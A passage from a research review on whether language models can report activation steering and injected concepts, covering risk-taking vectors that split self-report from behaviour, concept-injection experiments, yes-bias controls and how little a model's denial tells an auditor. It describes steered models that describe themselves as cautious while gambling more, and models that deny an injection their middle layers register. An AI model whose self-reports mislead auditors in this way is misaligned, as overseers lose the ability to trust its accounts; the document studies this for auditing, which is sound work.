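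A few of these exceptions are probably due to chance. Ferrara checked 441 combinations and found 22 in which the signal for the injected state was significantly stronger with the vector than without it. With the 95% intervals used, up to about 11 of these could have occurred by chance. In 13 of the 22, the signal was only a shift in the relative probabilities of two options, which need not change the model's choice. Ferrara also compared the model's choices in 162 combinations and found that they moved towards the injected state in 6 and away from it in 20. The stronger signals are harder to attribute to chance. With the adapter, Qwen2.5-7B completed the sentence "Right now I feel" with words of fear in 24% of trials under the fear vector and never from the text alone.

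The layer of injection may also matter. Rubin and colleagues found that OLMo 3 32B identified the altered sentence 90% of the time when they injected at the first layer, but only 38% at layer 6. A model that fails to report a vector added in the middle of the network might therefore report one added earlier. Ferrara checked this by injecting at layer 8 in the two smaller models. This made them more likely to choose sadness, joy or the ocean over an alternative, but no more likely to choose pain.

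### The earlier study of eight models

The pain study uses Open-Weight Masked Introspection (OWMI), a framework Ferrara had built a few months earlier. It runs a model on a question from an existing benchmark, once normally and once with an internal component altered, and asks the model what changed. The reports must outperform sham runs, random perturbations and the text-only control. In the first OWMI study, Ferrara erased, rescaled or replaced activations in eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, from seven families including Llama, Gemma and Phi. These alterations had no emotional meaning.

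No model could reliably tell an alteration from a sham run. The most precise estimate, from 11,216 pairs of trials, was an AUC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Ferrara also used an equivalence test, which limits how large an undetected effect could be, and put the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

That very tight limit comes from only two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The comparison of all eight rests on 508 pairs and is much less precise. Two of the eight gave few usable answers, one of them because its reasoning ran past the maximum length. Ferrara's result also depends on how unreadable answers are treated. Counting them as no evidence of detection, instead of leaving them out, moved d′ from 0.004 to −0.12, a change larger than the measured effect.

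The random perturbations matched the targeted ones in their effect on the output in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. In Mistral they disturbed the output about 40% more, and in the other six models they were matched only in size. When a model's reports did respond, they usually responded to disturbance in general. For example, GLM-4-9B reported a change under 38% of random perturbations and 7% of targeted ones.

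Qwen2.5-7B said "no change" in every readable report, whether or not it had been altered. But Ferrara also asked how confident it was, and its average confidence was lower after an alteration (0.62) than in sham runs (0.86). Confidence alone distinguished altered runs from sham runs with an AUC of 0.65.

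## Steering risk-taking: separate directions for what a model says and what it does

Ferrara asked steered models whether anything had changed, a question they could answer correctly only by detecting the vector. A personality questionnaire doesn't require this, because a model that has become more reckless could describe itself as reckless without detecting the cause. If a model's answers changed with its behaviour, an auditor could repeat the questionnaire periodically and look for changes in the answers, which would take much less work than testing behaviour directly.

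Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether steering a model towards risk changes its answers and its behaviour together. They used four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one each from the Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Vectors built from a model's own choices changed how it gambled but hardly changed its answers. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-loving people did the opposite.

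Earlier work on unsteered models had already given reasons to doubt that their self-reports match their behavior. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues found in *The Personality Illusion* (2025) that telling a model to be agreeable raised its self-rated agreeableness but barely affected how often it gave in to a user's opinion. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models more specific questions, such as how they intended to play a particular card game. The answers correlated only weakly with the models' play, at 0.22 in the same conversation and 0.12 in a separate one.

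These comparisons don't show why the two differ. A questionnaire and a card game are different prompts, so they may put the model in different internal states. Steering reduces this problem because the experimenter can add the same vector in both situations.

### Two games and two questionnaires

In the Columbia Card Task, a player faces 32 face-down cards. Most of them earn points, but a known number are loss cards, and turning one over ends the round with a large penalty. The model reads how many loss cards there are and how much it could win or lose, then states how many cards it would turn. Kocielnik and colleagues did not sample an answer. They read the probability of every possible number and calculated

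score = log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 cards or fewer)

A higher score means more risk-taking. In the balloon task, each pump adds money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is lost. The model states in advance how many pumps it would make, and the score again compares the upper half of the range with the lower half.

The balloon scores are a weaker guide than the card scores to what the models would write. Valid answers had a median of 98% of the probability in the card task but only 4% in the balloon task, because the models rarely replied with a bare number.

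In one of the questionnaires, DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things, such as bungee jumping or betting a day's income at the horse races. The other, the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), measures five broad personality traits with items such as "is talkative" and never mentions risk. To get a single risk score from it, the researchers used a profile from research on people, in which risk-takers tend to be more extraverted and open, and less neurotic, agreeable and conscientious.

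### Four sources for a risk vector

The researchers compared nine methods of building a vector, in four families. The table gives one example from each.

| Source of the vector | Risk-seeking side | Cautious side |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" | An instruction to flip very few cards |
| The model's own choices | Card games in which the model would turn many cards | Card games in which it would turn few |
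| Descriptions of risk-takers | Someone who goes skydiving without hesitation | Someone who avoids dangerous sports |
| Big Five profiles | Someone outgoing, imaginative, careless, cold and calm | Someone reserved, conventional, organised, kind and anxious |

The choice vectors need no written description of risk. In one version, the researchers showed the model 32 set-ups of the card game, ranked them by how many cards it would turn on average, and took the difference of means between the upper and lower halves. The last two families both describe a kind of person without mentioning the games, so we can call them both "trait vectors".

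The researchers added each vector to eight or nine middle layers of the model at every token. They measured its strength in standard deviations of the activations' normal variation along that vector, and used one standard deviation in the main experiments. The dose in the pain study uses a different scale. The vector stayed on while the model answered the questionnaire, so a fading effect cannot explain an unchanged score. The games and questionnaires were in separate conversations, so the model could not simply match its earlier answers.

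### Measuring effects against random vectors

Some models respond more strongly than others, whatever the vector. On the card task, steering effects varied ten times as much in Qwen as in Ministral, so an average of raw scores would mostly reflect Qwen.

Kocielnik and colleagues therefore compared each effect with those of random vectors in the same model. They added each steering vector once in the positive direction and once in the negative, and called the difference between the two scores its swing. They did the same with eight random vectors, each under four different system prompts, and calculated the standard deviation of the resulting 32 swings, which is one control SD. If one control SD is 0.02, for example, a steering vector with a swing of 0.84 has an effect of 42 control SDs.

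An effect counted if its average differed from the random-vector average by more than 3.5 control SDs in the intended direction. This threshold comes from the t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom, where 1% of values fall beyond ±3.5. The t-distribution accounts for the uncertainty of estimating a spread from only eight random vectors.

An effect of many control SDs is not necessarily a large change in behaviour. Choice vectors built from the card task moved the log-odds of turning more than half the cards by 0.85 or 1.77, depending on the method. Centred on even odds, these shifts would be the difference between a 40% and a 60% chance, or between 29% and 71%.

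The unit also works poorly for DOSPERT. On the other three measures, models that responded strongly to random vectors also responded strongly to the steering vectors, but on DOSPERT the two responses were almost unrelated. The researchers regard the pooled DOSPERT results as their weakest.

### Which vectors changed what

In the next table, a cell is one method in one model on one game or questionnaire, and the medians are in control SDs.

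| Vectors | Behaviour: cells past the threshold | Behaviour: median | Self-report: cells past the threshold | Self-report: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 on the BFI, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | weak and inconsistent | 1.8 |
| Trait descriptions | 0 of 40 | 0.7 for risk-takers, 0.4 for Big Five | 31 of 40 | 6.6 for risk-takers, 8.9 for Big Five |

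The results for behaviour in the first two rows come from vectors tested on the game they were built from.

Stronger steering did not change the pattern. The researchers varied the strength from half to eight times the main setting and recalculated the control SD each time. The average effect of the trait vectors on behaviour never exceeded 1.3 control SDs. A few individual cells passed the threshold at high strengths, but some of them moved in the wrong direction, with Qwen becoming more cautious on the card task. The choice vectors' effect on behaviour rose to 108 control SDs and then fell as the answers approached the limits of the game. Their average effect on self-report stayed between 1.8 and 3.4 control SDs.

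The researchers built most trait vectors from activations on neutral text, but built the choice and instruction vectors from activations just before the model chose. This difference could matter, since Ye and colleagues found that the position of the activations strongly affects how well a vector steers.

Kocielnik and colleagues answer this objection by putting the same descriptions into the system prompt, without a vector. The prompts generally had much larger effects than the vectors at the main strength. But the trait descriptions still mostly affected self-report. A median of 15% of their combined effect was on behaviour, compared with 51% for the task instructions. The position of the measurement therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

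### Are the directions really separate?

If one internal sense of "I take risks" guided both the gambling and the answers, the vectors that change them should point in similar directions. Instead, the choice vectors and trait vectors were nearly at right angles in all four models. (The J-space experiments split a single concept vector in two, whereas these are vectors from different sources.)

Small overlaps can still matter, so the researchers also removed them. They took the directions that affect the other kind of output, turned them into perpendicular unit vectors q₁, q₂ and so on, and subtracted the shared part from the steering vector v before adding it to the model:

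v′ = v − (v·q₁)q₁ − (v·q₂)q₂ − …

The choice vectors kept 92% of their effect on behaviour. The instruction vectors kept 97% of their effect on behaviour and 102% of their effect on self-report, which is within the margin of error of 100%. This is a meaningful test because removing a small part of a vector can greatly reduce its effect. In another comparison, removing 5% of an instruction vector's length eliminated 59% of its effect.

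The instruction vectors moved both behaviour and self-report, so they seem to be the exception to the split. But telling a model to flip as many cards as possible prompts it to give a large number as well as to take risks. The researchers built 12 vectors for such surface cues. One of them, which contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with the same sentence about few cards, had a larger effect on the card task than the vector from the command to take maximum risks.

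After the researchers removed all 12 cues, the instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% interval 18 to 47%). A different way of averaging gives 14%. The remaining effect did not pass the threshold at any strength they tested. The choice vectors, by comparison, kept 74% of their effect.

This test may be too strict on the instruction vectors. In the card task, taking a risk means turning over many cards, so removing the cue for "many" may also remove part of the instruction's meaning. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the cues may express part of the intended strategy. Even so, the result leaves little evidence that the instruction vectors work through a general willingness to take risks.

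Separate directions at the point of injection also do not prove that the model handles behaviour and self-report separately afterwards. When the researchers removed the choice directions from all the model's activations, instead of just from the injected vector, the instruction vectors kept only 29% of their effect on self-report. They do not interpret this result, but the removal may damage something the model needs to turn a steering effect into a different number. In a related test, removing the 12 surface cues from all the activations eliminated the effect of steering on self-report, while removing 12 random directions left it almost unchanged.

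### Saying one thing and doing the other

Because the two kinds of vector are nearly independent, combining them can make a model's self-report differ from its behaviour. When Kocielnik and colleagues combined choice and trait vectors that pointed the same way, behaviour and self-report moved together in 91% of cases. When the vectors pointed in opposite ways, behaviour and self-report moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

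Steering was about equally likely to produce models that gambled more while describing themselves as more cautious, or models that did the reverse. An auditor would have more reason to worry about the first kind.

These percentages count only the direction of each change, so a small shift in the answers counts as much as a large one. The combinations that reversed the answers most reliably also had much weaker effects on behaviour. The percentages leave out DOSPERT for Qwen and OLMo, where the trait vectors did not push the answers towards risk. Including these cases lowers the overall rate from 77% to about 71%.

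### What a questionnaire would tell an auditor

An auditor might give a model the BFI before and after possible tampering. If the tampering used a choice vector, the score would probably stay the same while the model gambled differently, and the auditor would be falsely reassured. A trait vector could cause a false alarm, because the model would describe itself differently but gamble much as before. If both were used, the change in score could suggest the opposite of the actual change in gambling.

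A flat score shows only that the questionnaire did not detect the change. It is not a false denial like those in the pain study, because none of the questions is about steering.

Better questions alone may not fix this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) replaced human personality items with 300 items about language models' habits, such as refusing too often or agreeing too readily. The models' answers still did not track their behaviour, except on wordiness. Those models were not steered, but the result makes it less likely that the BFI's human vocabulary is the only problem.

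### A disposition or a habit in one game?

The strongest reason to doubt the split between words and behaviour is that the choice vectors hardly worked outside the game they came from, keeping only 7% of their effect when applied to the other game. For instance, a vector built from the balloon task moved the balloon score by 1.63 and the card score by 0.03.

A general taste for risk should show up in both games. These vectors may instead represent a habit specific to one game, such as naming a high number of cards. They might also represent how favourable a set-up looks, since those where the model turned many cards presumably had fewer loss cards or better stakes.

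In that case, an unchanged questionnaire score could be accurate. A person who has learned to turn over more cards in one game has no reason to change their answer about skydiving. The BFI and DOSPERT would then be the wrong questionnaires to use, and the model might answer correctly if asked how many cards it usually turns over. Kocielnik and colleagues did not ask the steered models this kind of question. The weak correlations in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* suggest that a specific question may not help much, but those models were not steered, so there may have been little change for their answers to reflect.

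The objection does not affect the trait vectors. They changed how the models described themselves on questionnaires about general tendencies but did not reliably change behaviour in either game. That result would be harder to explain as a habit from a single task.

Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study that found a similar gap in people. Scores on risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but scores on behavioural tests agreed only weakly with the questionnaires and with each other. Part of the mismatch in the models may therefore arise because the tests do not measure a single trait even in humans.

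### When learning to choose changes the self-description

Other experiments have found vectors that change both choices and self-descriptions. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained a single vector to make Gemma 3 12B consistently choose the risky or the safe option in many invented scenarios. The scenarios never labelled the options this way, yet the steered model could identify itself as risky or safe.

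In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the same in Gemma-2-9B. They used a small adapter to train the model on risky economic choices, then extracted a single vector from the changes the adapter made. With that vector, the model described its preference for risk correctly in 100% of responses. The questions included whether it preferred risk or safety and how it would rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100.

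Lindsey interprets such results as evidence that a model's awareness of its own tendencies is at least partly introspective. But the vector may just make words about risk more likely, especially in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where it acted on the last token before the answer. A related vector for safe behaviour promoted words such as "cautious" under the logit lens. An effect on word choice would explain a one-word answer more easily than a rating from 0 to 100. Asking the steered model to rate someone else's attitude to risk, as Ferrara did with emotions, would help distinguish the two explanations.

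Choice-based vectors can also change how a model rates risks. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles and looked for the direction in its activations that best predicted its preferences. Steering along that direction changed the model's decisions in new gambles and its ratings of how risky 150 everyday activities were. A vector made by contrasting words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect on the decisions, which fits the results for the trait vectors.

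Zhu and colleagues calculated a separate vector for each layer, and the most effective layer was 39 for choices and 8 for risk ratings. Their results therefore do not show that a single vector produced all the effects. Rating an activity as less risky is also different from describing oneself as a risk-taker.

The studies might disagree because their vectors were built from different ranges of choices. Wang and colleagues trained on many scenarios, where a general preference for risk is an efficient solution, whereas each choice vector in the four-model study came from a single game. But the studies also used different models, and one trained a vector to produce a behaviour while the other averaged activations. A direct test would build choice vectors from many kinds of gamble in the same four models, check that they work in a game not used to build them, and then repeat both questionnaires.

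## Asking models whether a concept has been injected

None of the risk questionnaires asked the models whether someone had steered them. An experimenter can ask this directly, and always knows the right answer. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, published the best-known experiments that do so in October 2025, using a method called concept injection. Other researchers have since found that open-weight models sometimes notice an injected concept, as Claude Opus 4.1 does, but they mostly disagree about what the models notice. They have also found models that answer "no" while their middle layers favour "yes", which limits what anyone can conclude from a denial.

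### The question and how Lindsey scored the answers

In Lindsey's prompt, an interpretability researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half the trials. The experimenter fills in "Ok" as the model's reply, then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts at the line break before this question and continues while the model answers.

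Lindsey built vectors for 50 randomly chosen words from "Tell me about [word]" prompts, the same recipe as in the J-space experiments.

To rule out inference from the model's own text, Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the model says it has noticed a thought, without having mentioned the concept yet, and then names the concept correctly. In one example, the vector came from the difference between a prompt in capital letters and an ordinary one. Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It also called the thought "overly intense", which Lindsey suspects is embellishment.

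Opus 4.1 had a 20% success rate when Lindsey injected concepts about two-thirds of the way through the model. Claude Opus 4 roughly matched this rate. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In 100 runs without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect a thought. When Lindsey injected concepts in even later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without recognising it as an injected thought, or recognised it only after writing the word.

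The size of the disturbance does not explain the successful detections. Opus 4.1 detected no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at four times the best strength, and then it detected only 9 in 100. However, it detected the exact opposites of the concept vectors about as often as the originals at twice the best strength. These opposites have no obvious meaning, and the words the model claimed to detect, such as "Pennsylvania" and "mirror", followed no pattern.

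Detection also depended on explaining the experiment to the model. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without that explanation, the share of affirmative answers rose from 20% without an injection to 42% with one, but only 2 of the 50 answers under injection suggested that the model had detected the concept. Someone who steers a model secretly will not explain the set-up first, so this result is closer to real use than the 20% detection rate measured with an explanation.

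### Making a model accept a word it did not choose

Lindsey also tested whether models consult their earlier activations without being asked to introspect. The model reads a sentence and is asked to say the first word that comes to mind, but the experimenter writes the answer for it. If the experimenter writes "bread" after a sentence that has nothing to do with bread, the model will usually say the word was an accident when asked about it.

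Lindsey then injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the word appeared. The model tended to say that it had meant to write "bread", and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Injecting the same vector after the word, while the model read the question about its intentions, did not have a similar effect. The model therefore seems to compare the word with what it was representing beforehand. Injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the model. It had no effect at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

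Here the model's access to its own activations makes its report less accurate. The experimenter chose the word and inserted the apparent intention, but the model reported both as its own. A steered model that describes its behaviour as its own choice could be making the same mistake.

### Does the injection just push the model towards "yes"?

The push towards "yes" that Hahami and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B accounts for all of that model's apparent detection. They measured how far the model's score for "YES" exceeded its score for "NO". In the first layer, their strongest injection raised this difference by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 for factual questions whose answer is no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

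The 97% accuracy in that experiment also depends on the scoring method, because the researchers counted any increase above the model's usual score as a detection. Without an injection, the difference was −3.96, so even after a rise of 3.19 the model still favoured "NO" on average. If we ignore all other words, the chance of "YES" rose from about 2% to 32%.

Lindsey ran the same kind of control on Claude and found no increase in affirmative answers to unrelated questions, so a general push towards "yes" does not explain the results for Opus 4.1. Lederman and Mahowald used stricter controls on Qwen3-235B, with questions that resembled the injection prompt. At one layer and strength, the steered model claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent trials, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. At many layers, it was also as likely to say that another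 model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on the layers where the question about the model itself clearly produced more "yes" answers than any of these controls. Some of the effect remains at those layers, but simple factual questions alone would not have revealed much of the bias.

A better solution is to ask a question that a model can't answer correctly just by tending to say "yes". Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked Llama which one. Llama was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it identified the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both abilities disappeared when the injection was made after roughly the first third of the network. Attention needs several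 layers to carry the injection's effect to the answer, and meanwhile the network's activations gradually return towards normal.

These prompts told the model that there was an injection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also allowed the answer "none". The researchers injected a concept at one of ten tokens and looked only at the first word of the answer, so the model could not use its own earlier output as a clue. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the tokens.

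| Model | Injection: correct token named | No injection: correct answer "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Random vectors of the same length produced fewer correct answers than guessing would, so the models were not simply reacting to a large disturbance. The averages somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers tested only concepts that had done well in a calibration run. Accuracy also varied widely between formats, which the averages don't show. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials with no injected concept.

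Locating a disturbance may also be easier than it sounds. Rubin and colleagues tested OLMo 3 32B throughout its training, using injections four times as long as a typical activation. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, a linear probe could identify the altered sentence 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. The model later reached 90% accuracy, but it may only have learned to use a trace that had been easy to read almost from the start, a much narrower skill than examining its own reasoning.

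### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey's score requires the model both to notice the injection and to name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that noticing and naming are separate, and that models name the right concept mainly because steering makes them talk about it. Their first evidence was that models often wrongly guessed "apple". Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, as though the model defaulted to typical nouns.

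They then tried to change either detection or naming without changing the other. In one experiment, they replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the injected concept, such as "Bread". At the layers where this helped most, it raised correct naming in Qwen by 17.7 percentage points and detection by 11.4. The model still gave no false alarms in sham runs, so an odd word in its own reply was not enough to make it claim an injection.

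In another experiment, the injection stopped at the end of the question. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones appeared after about 43 words on average for one of the injection layers. These results suggest that the model first detects that something is odd, and that the continuing injection may then push it towards the right word.

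It is easy to get a model to name the injected concept once someone else has claimed on its behalf that it detects one. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports such a test on Mamba-3 and Nemotron, two models that keep information in a recurrent state. As in the J-space experiments on Claude, the evaluators supplied the claim of detection, then checked whether the next word was the injected concept. It was for 49 of 101 concepts in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron.

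The argument weakens the idea that correctly naming the concept proves the model inspected the content of its activations. Lindsey's successes still have value, since the model had to detect the injection before it named anything.

### Privileged access

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning that the model must need information from its internal states that is not available in the text. Some well-known experiments fail this condition. In one, Llama models learned to predict labels that the experimenters had computed from the models' activations on short stories about right and wrong. Singh and colleagues showed that a classifier could predict one set of these labels just as well from the stories' word embeddings, with no access to later activations. When they replaced another set with labels unrelated to the stories'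 meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

Concept injection meets this condition because the text is the same with and without the vector. The second condition is harder. The model has to represent something about its own state, such as "my normal processing has changed", and a correct answer alone cannot show that it does. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length. The rule would detect many injections without monitoring anything in this sense.

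Even Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a test like Lindsey's, often reported an injected thought when the prompt merely told them they were obsessed with a concept. When the researchers added a separate answer option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B did little better than chance, and Qwen3-32B mostly chose "no intervention".

In a separate experiment, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept into Claude models as they read a sentence. The models could both copy out the sentence and name the injected concept much more often than chance, so they do not simply mistake the concept for something they have read. But Lindsey told the models which of the two to report, so the experiment does not show that a model can tell by itself whether a concept came from the text or from an injection.

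Zou and colleagues question the standard itself. They count detecting an anomaly as introspection if the cause is internal and the answer does not just translate the injected vector into words. Someone checking a model for tampering does not need to settle this dispute, because they can read the prompt and rule out odd instructions. A bigger problem for them is that the model sometimes fails to notice anything.

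### A default "No" and the features that suppress it

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-authored, investigates those failures, mostly using Gemma 3 27B. At the paper's main settings, the model detected about 39% of injections and raised no false alarms.

Macar and colleagues traced these answers with transcoders, which approximate the MLP layers of a model (the parts that process each token position separately) and break their computation into many features. Some features, which they call gates, push the model towards "No". The most important gate, in layer 45 of 62, is most active when there is no injection. Other features, which they call evidence carriers, respond more strongly the further the activation moves in a particular direction. Each injected concept activates a different set of carriers, but all these sets suppress the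 same few gates. If the carriers suppress the gates enough, the model no longer defaults to "No" and can report the injection.

Two interventions support this account. When the researchers left the injection in place but reset about 200 gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from a run with an injection into one without, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25% of trials. Resetting the gates had less effect on how often the model named the concept after a supplied "yes", which fell from 57.7% to 46.2%. This again suggests that detection and naming use largely different mechanisms.

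The circuit also provides evidence against the yes-bias explanation. If detection came only from a push towards "yes" along a single direction, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger it. Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them in each direction. The model detected both injections in 23% of pairs, so a push along one direction cannot fully explain detection, though it may still contribute.

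Zou and colleagues found a similar division among attention heads in their task. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influences whether the model reports any position, while one or two later heads help choose which position it reports. When they reset the first group to its values from a clean run, the model tended to answer "none", even when the later heads still supplied the location. Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered in Gemma 3 27B, but the tasks and models differ, and Zou and colleagues selected their heads as a group. In both accounts, a model can have information about the injection and still deny it.

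### Where the default comes from

Pretraining alone does not teach models to distinguish injected trials from sham runs. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported detecting a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not a concept had been injected. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B after each stage of its later training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, did not help. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. False alarms fell to about zero, and the model still detected some injections. The subject of the training examples made little difference.

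The same training may also make models too reluctant to say yes. Macar and colleagues suspected that models that learn to refuse requests also learn to deny having thoughts. They removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations and repeated the test with a weaker injection. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. The gates still worked after this change, so they are not simply part of the refusal mechanism.

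A second method kept false alarms at zero. The researchers trained a single constant vector, added in one layer, to make the model answer correctly for 400 concepts. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by 75 percentage points, and detection with correct naming rose by 55. The vector helped even when the researchers injected the concept in a later layer. Macar and colleagues conclude that it mainly makes the model more likely to report something it already registers. Because the vector was trained on correct answers, the result shows what Gemma can do after a little training, but is weaker evidence of what it would tell an ordinary user.

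### Denial in words, detection in the middle layers

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for signs that models detect an injection even when they deny it. They injected one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first turn of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then removed the vector and asked about the injection in a second turn. The model could not infer the concept from its own wording, and its activations were not being steered while it answered, so it could only use traces that attention carried forward from the first turn.

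Given a plain description of the experiment, the model assigned "yes" an average probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Anyone sampling its answers would have concluded that it noticed nothing. But when the researchers applied the logit lens to each layer, a difference between the two conditions appeared at about layer 48 of 64, was largest around layers 58 to 62, and shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. The model's responses to questions with a clear yes or no answer hardly shifted, so a general push towards "yes" does not explain the signal.

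The researchers next added a document to the prompt. It explained how a transformer can pass information from earlier positions to later ones and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, while false alarms without one rose by only 0.6 percentage points, to 0.8%. Text of the same length about gardening or the history of introspection in human psychology helped much less.

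The document gives the model accurate information about itself, but it may work partly by persuading the model to drop its usual denial, since it also tells the model that it is wrong to believe it cannot introspect. The explanation did not have to be accurate. When the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights, the model did about as well as with the correct explanation. It did better still when asked a vague question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" at the moment. Its accuracy on that question was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text, where chance is 50%. The researchers acknowledge that a model could answer the vague question just because the concept is active, without recognising that anyone put it there.

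The same help affects other models differently. Qwen2.5-72B reached 89% with the correct explanation and the document. The document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. Qwen2.5-72B had almost never reported an injection in the tests by Singh and colleagues, so a model's failure with one prompt is weak evidence of how it would respond to another.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also had the model choose the injected concept from a numbered list in shuffled order, and they read its choice from a late layer. With the best prompt, this recovered 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits. The model chose correctly 99.9% of the time when the concept was "programming", but never when it was "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the effects of the injection persist, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. A trace of "death" in layer 62 can make the corresponding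 list number more likely without the model recognising that the concept was injected.

Ferrara's pain study, which had a null result, could have missed a signal that fades before the final layer, even though Ferrara checked the probabilities of the possible answers as well as the answers themselves. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not established why the signal fades. They suggest that the model was trained against making unusual claims, that such claims are rare in the training text, or that the model defaults to caution on unfamiliar questions. The gates in Gemma would fit the first explanation, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates in Qwen.

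### How much a denial tells us

We can estimate this from the rates of hits and false alarms. Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection. If H is the share of injections that the model reports and F is its share of false alarms, the chance that there was an injection after the model says no is

(1 − H) / [(1 − H) + (1 − F)]

A worthless denial leaves the chance at 50%, and a perfect one reduces it to zero.

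| Model and condition | H | F | Chance of an injection after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best settings | about 20% | 0% | 44% |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer | 54% | 0% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B, weaker injection | 10.8% | 0% | 47% |
| The same, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain explanation | 0.3% | 0.2% | 50% |
| The same, with the document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 38% |

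The figure for Opus 4.1 is an upper limit, because its 20% leaves out trials in which the model reported a thought but named the wrong one. The figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B use average probabilities, and those for Qwen3-235B leave out incoherent answers. Even so, a denial is weak evidence in every row that no concept was injected, and for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a plain explanation it is no evidence.

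Models consistently miss some concepts, so asking repeatedly helps less than it would if each answer were independent. Ten independent denials from Opus 4.1 would lower the chance of an injection to about 10%. But Gemma detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none, so it would deny a "monuments" vector however often someone asked.

In ordinary use, a model's denial is probably weaker evidence than the table suggests. The researchers told the models about the injections and chose favourable layers and strengths, which an auditor looking for unknown steering cannot do. But current models may detect more injections. Nearly all of these models came out in 2025 or earlier, and the two newest that Lindsey tested were the best at this task.

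A "yes" is much more informative. Opus 4.1 gave no false alarms in 100 sham runs, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. If so, when the model says it detects a thought and names one, the chance that a concept was injected is at least 87%, provided that nothing in the prompt is strange enough to cause the same answer.

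## Training models to detect steering

Most of the models in those experiments had not been trained to notice injections, which may partly explain their denials. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open-weight models to detect injections. The best model detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms. But the models detected only vectors that resembled those in training, and this ability did not help them resist steering.

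### How the training works

The models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers built a difference-of-means vector for each concept, much as Lindsey did, and added it at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model, at strengths from 0.5 to 16. (The strength multiplies the vector's natural length, so it is not a dose.)

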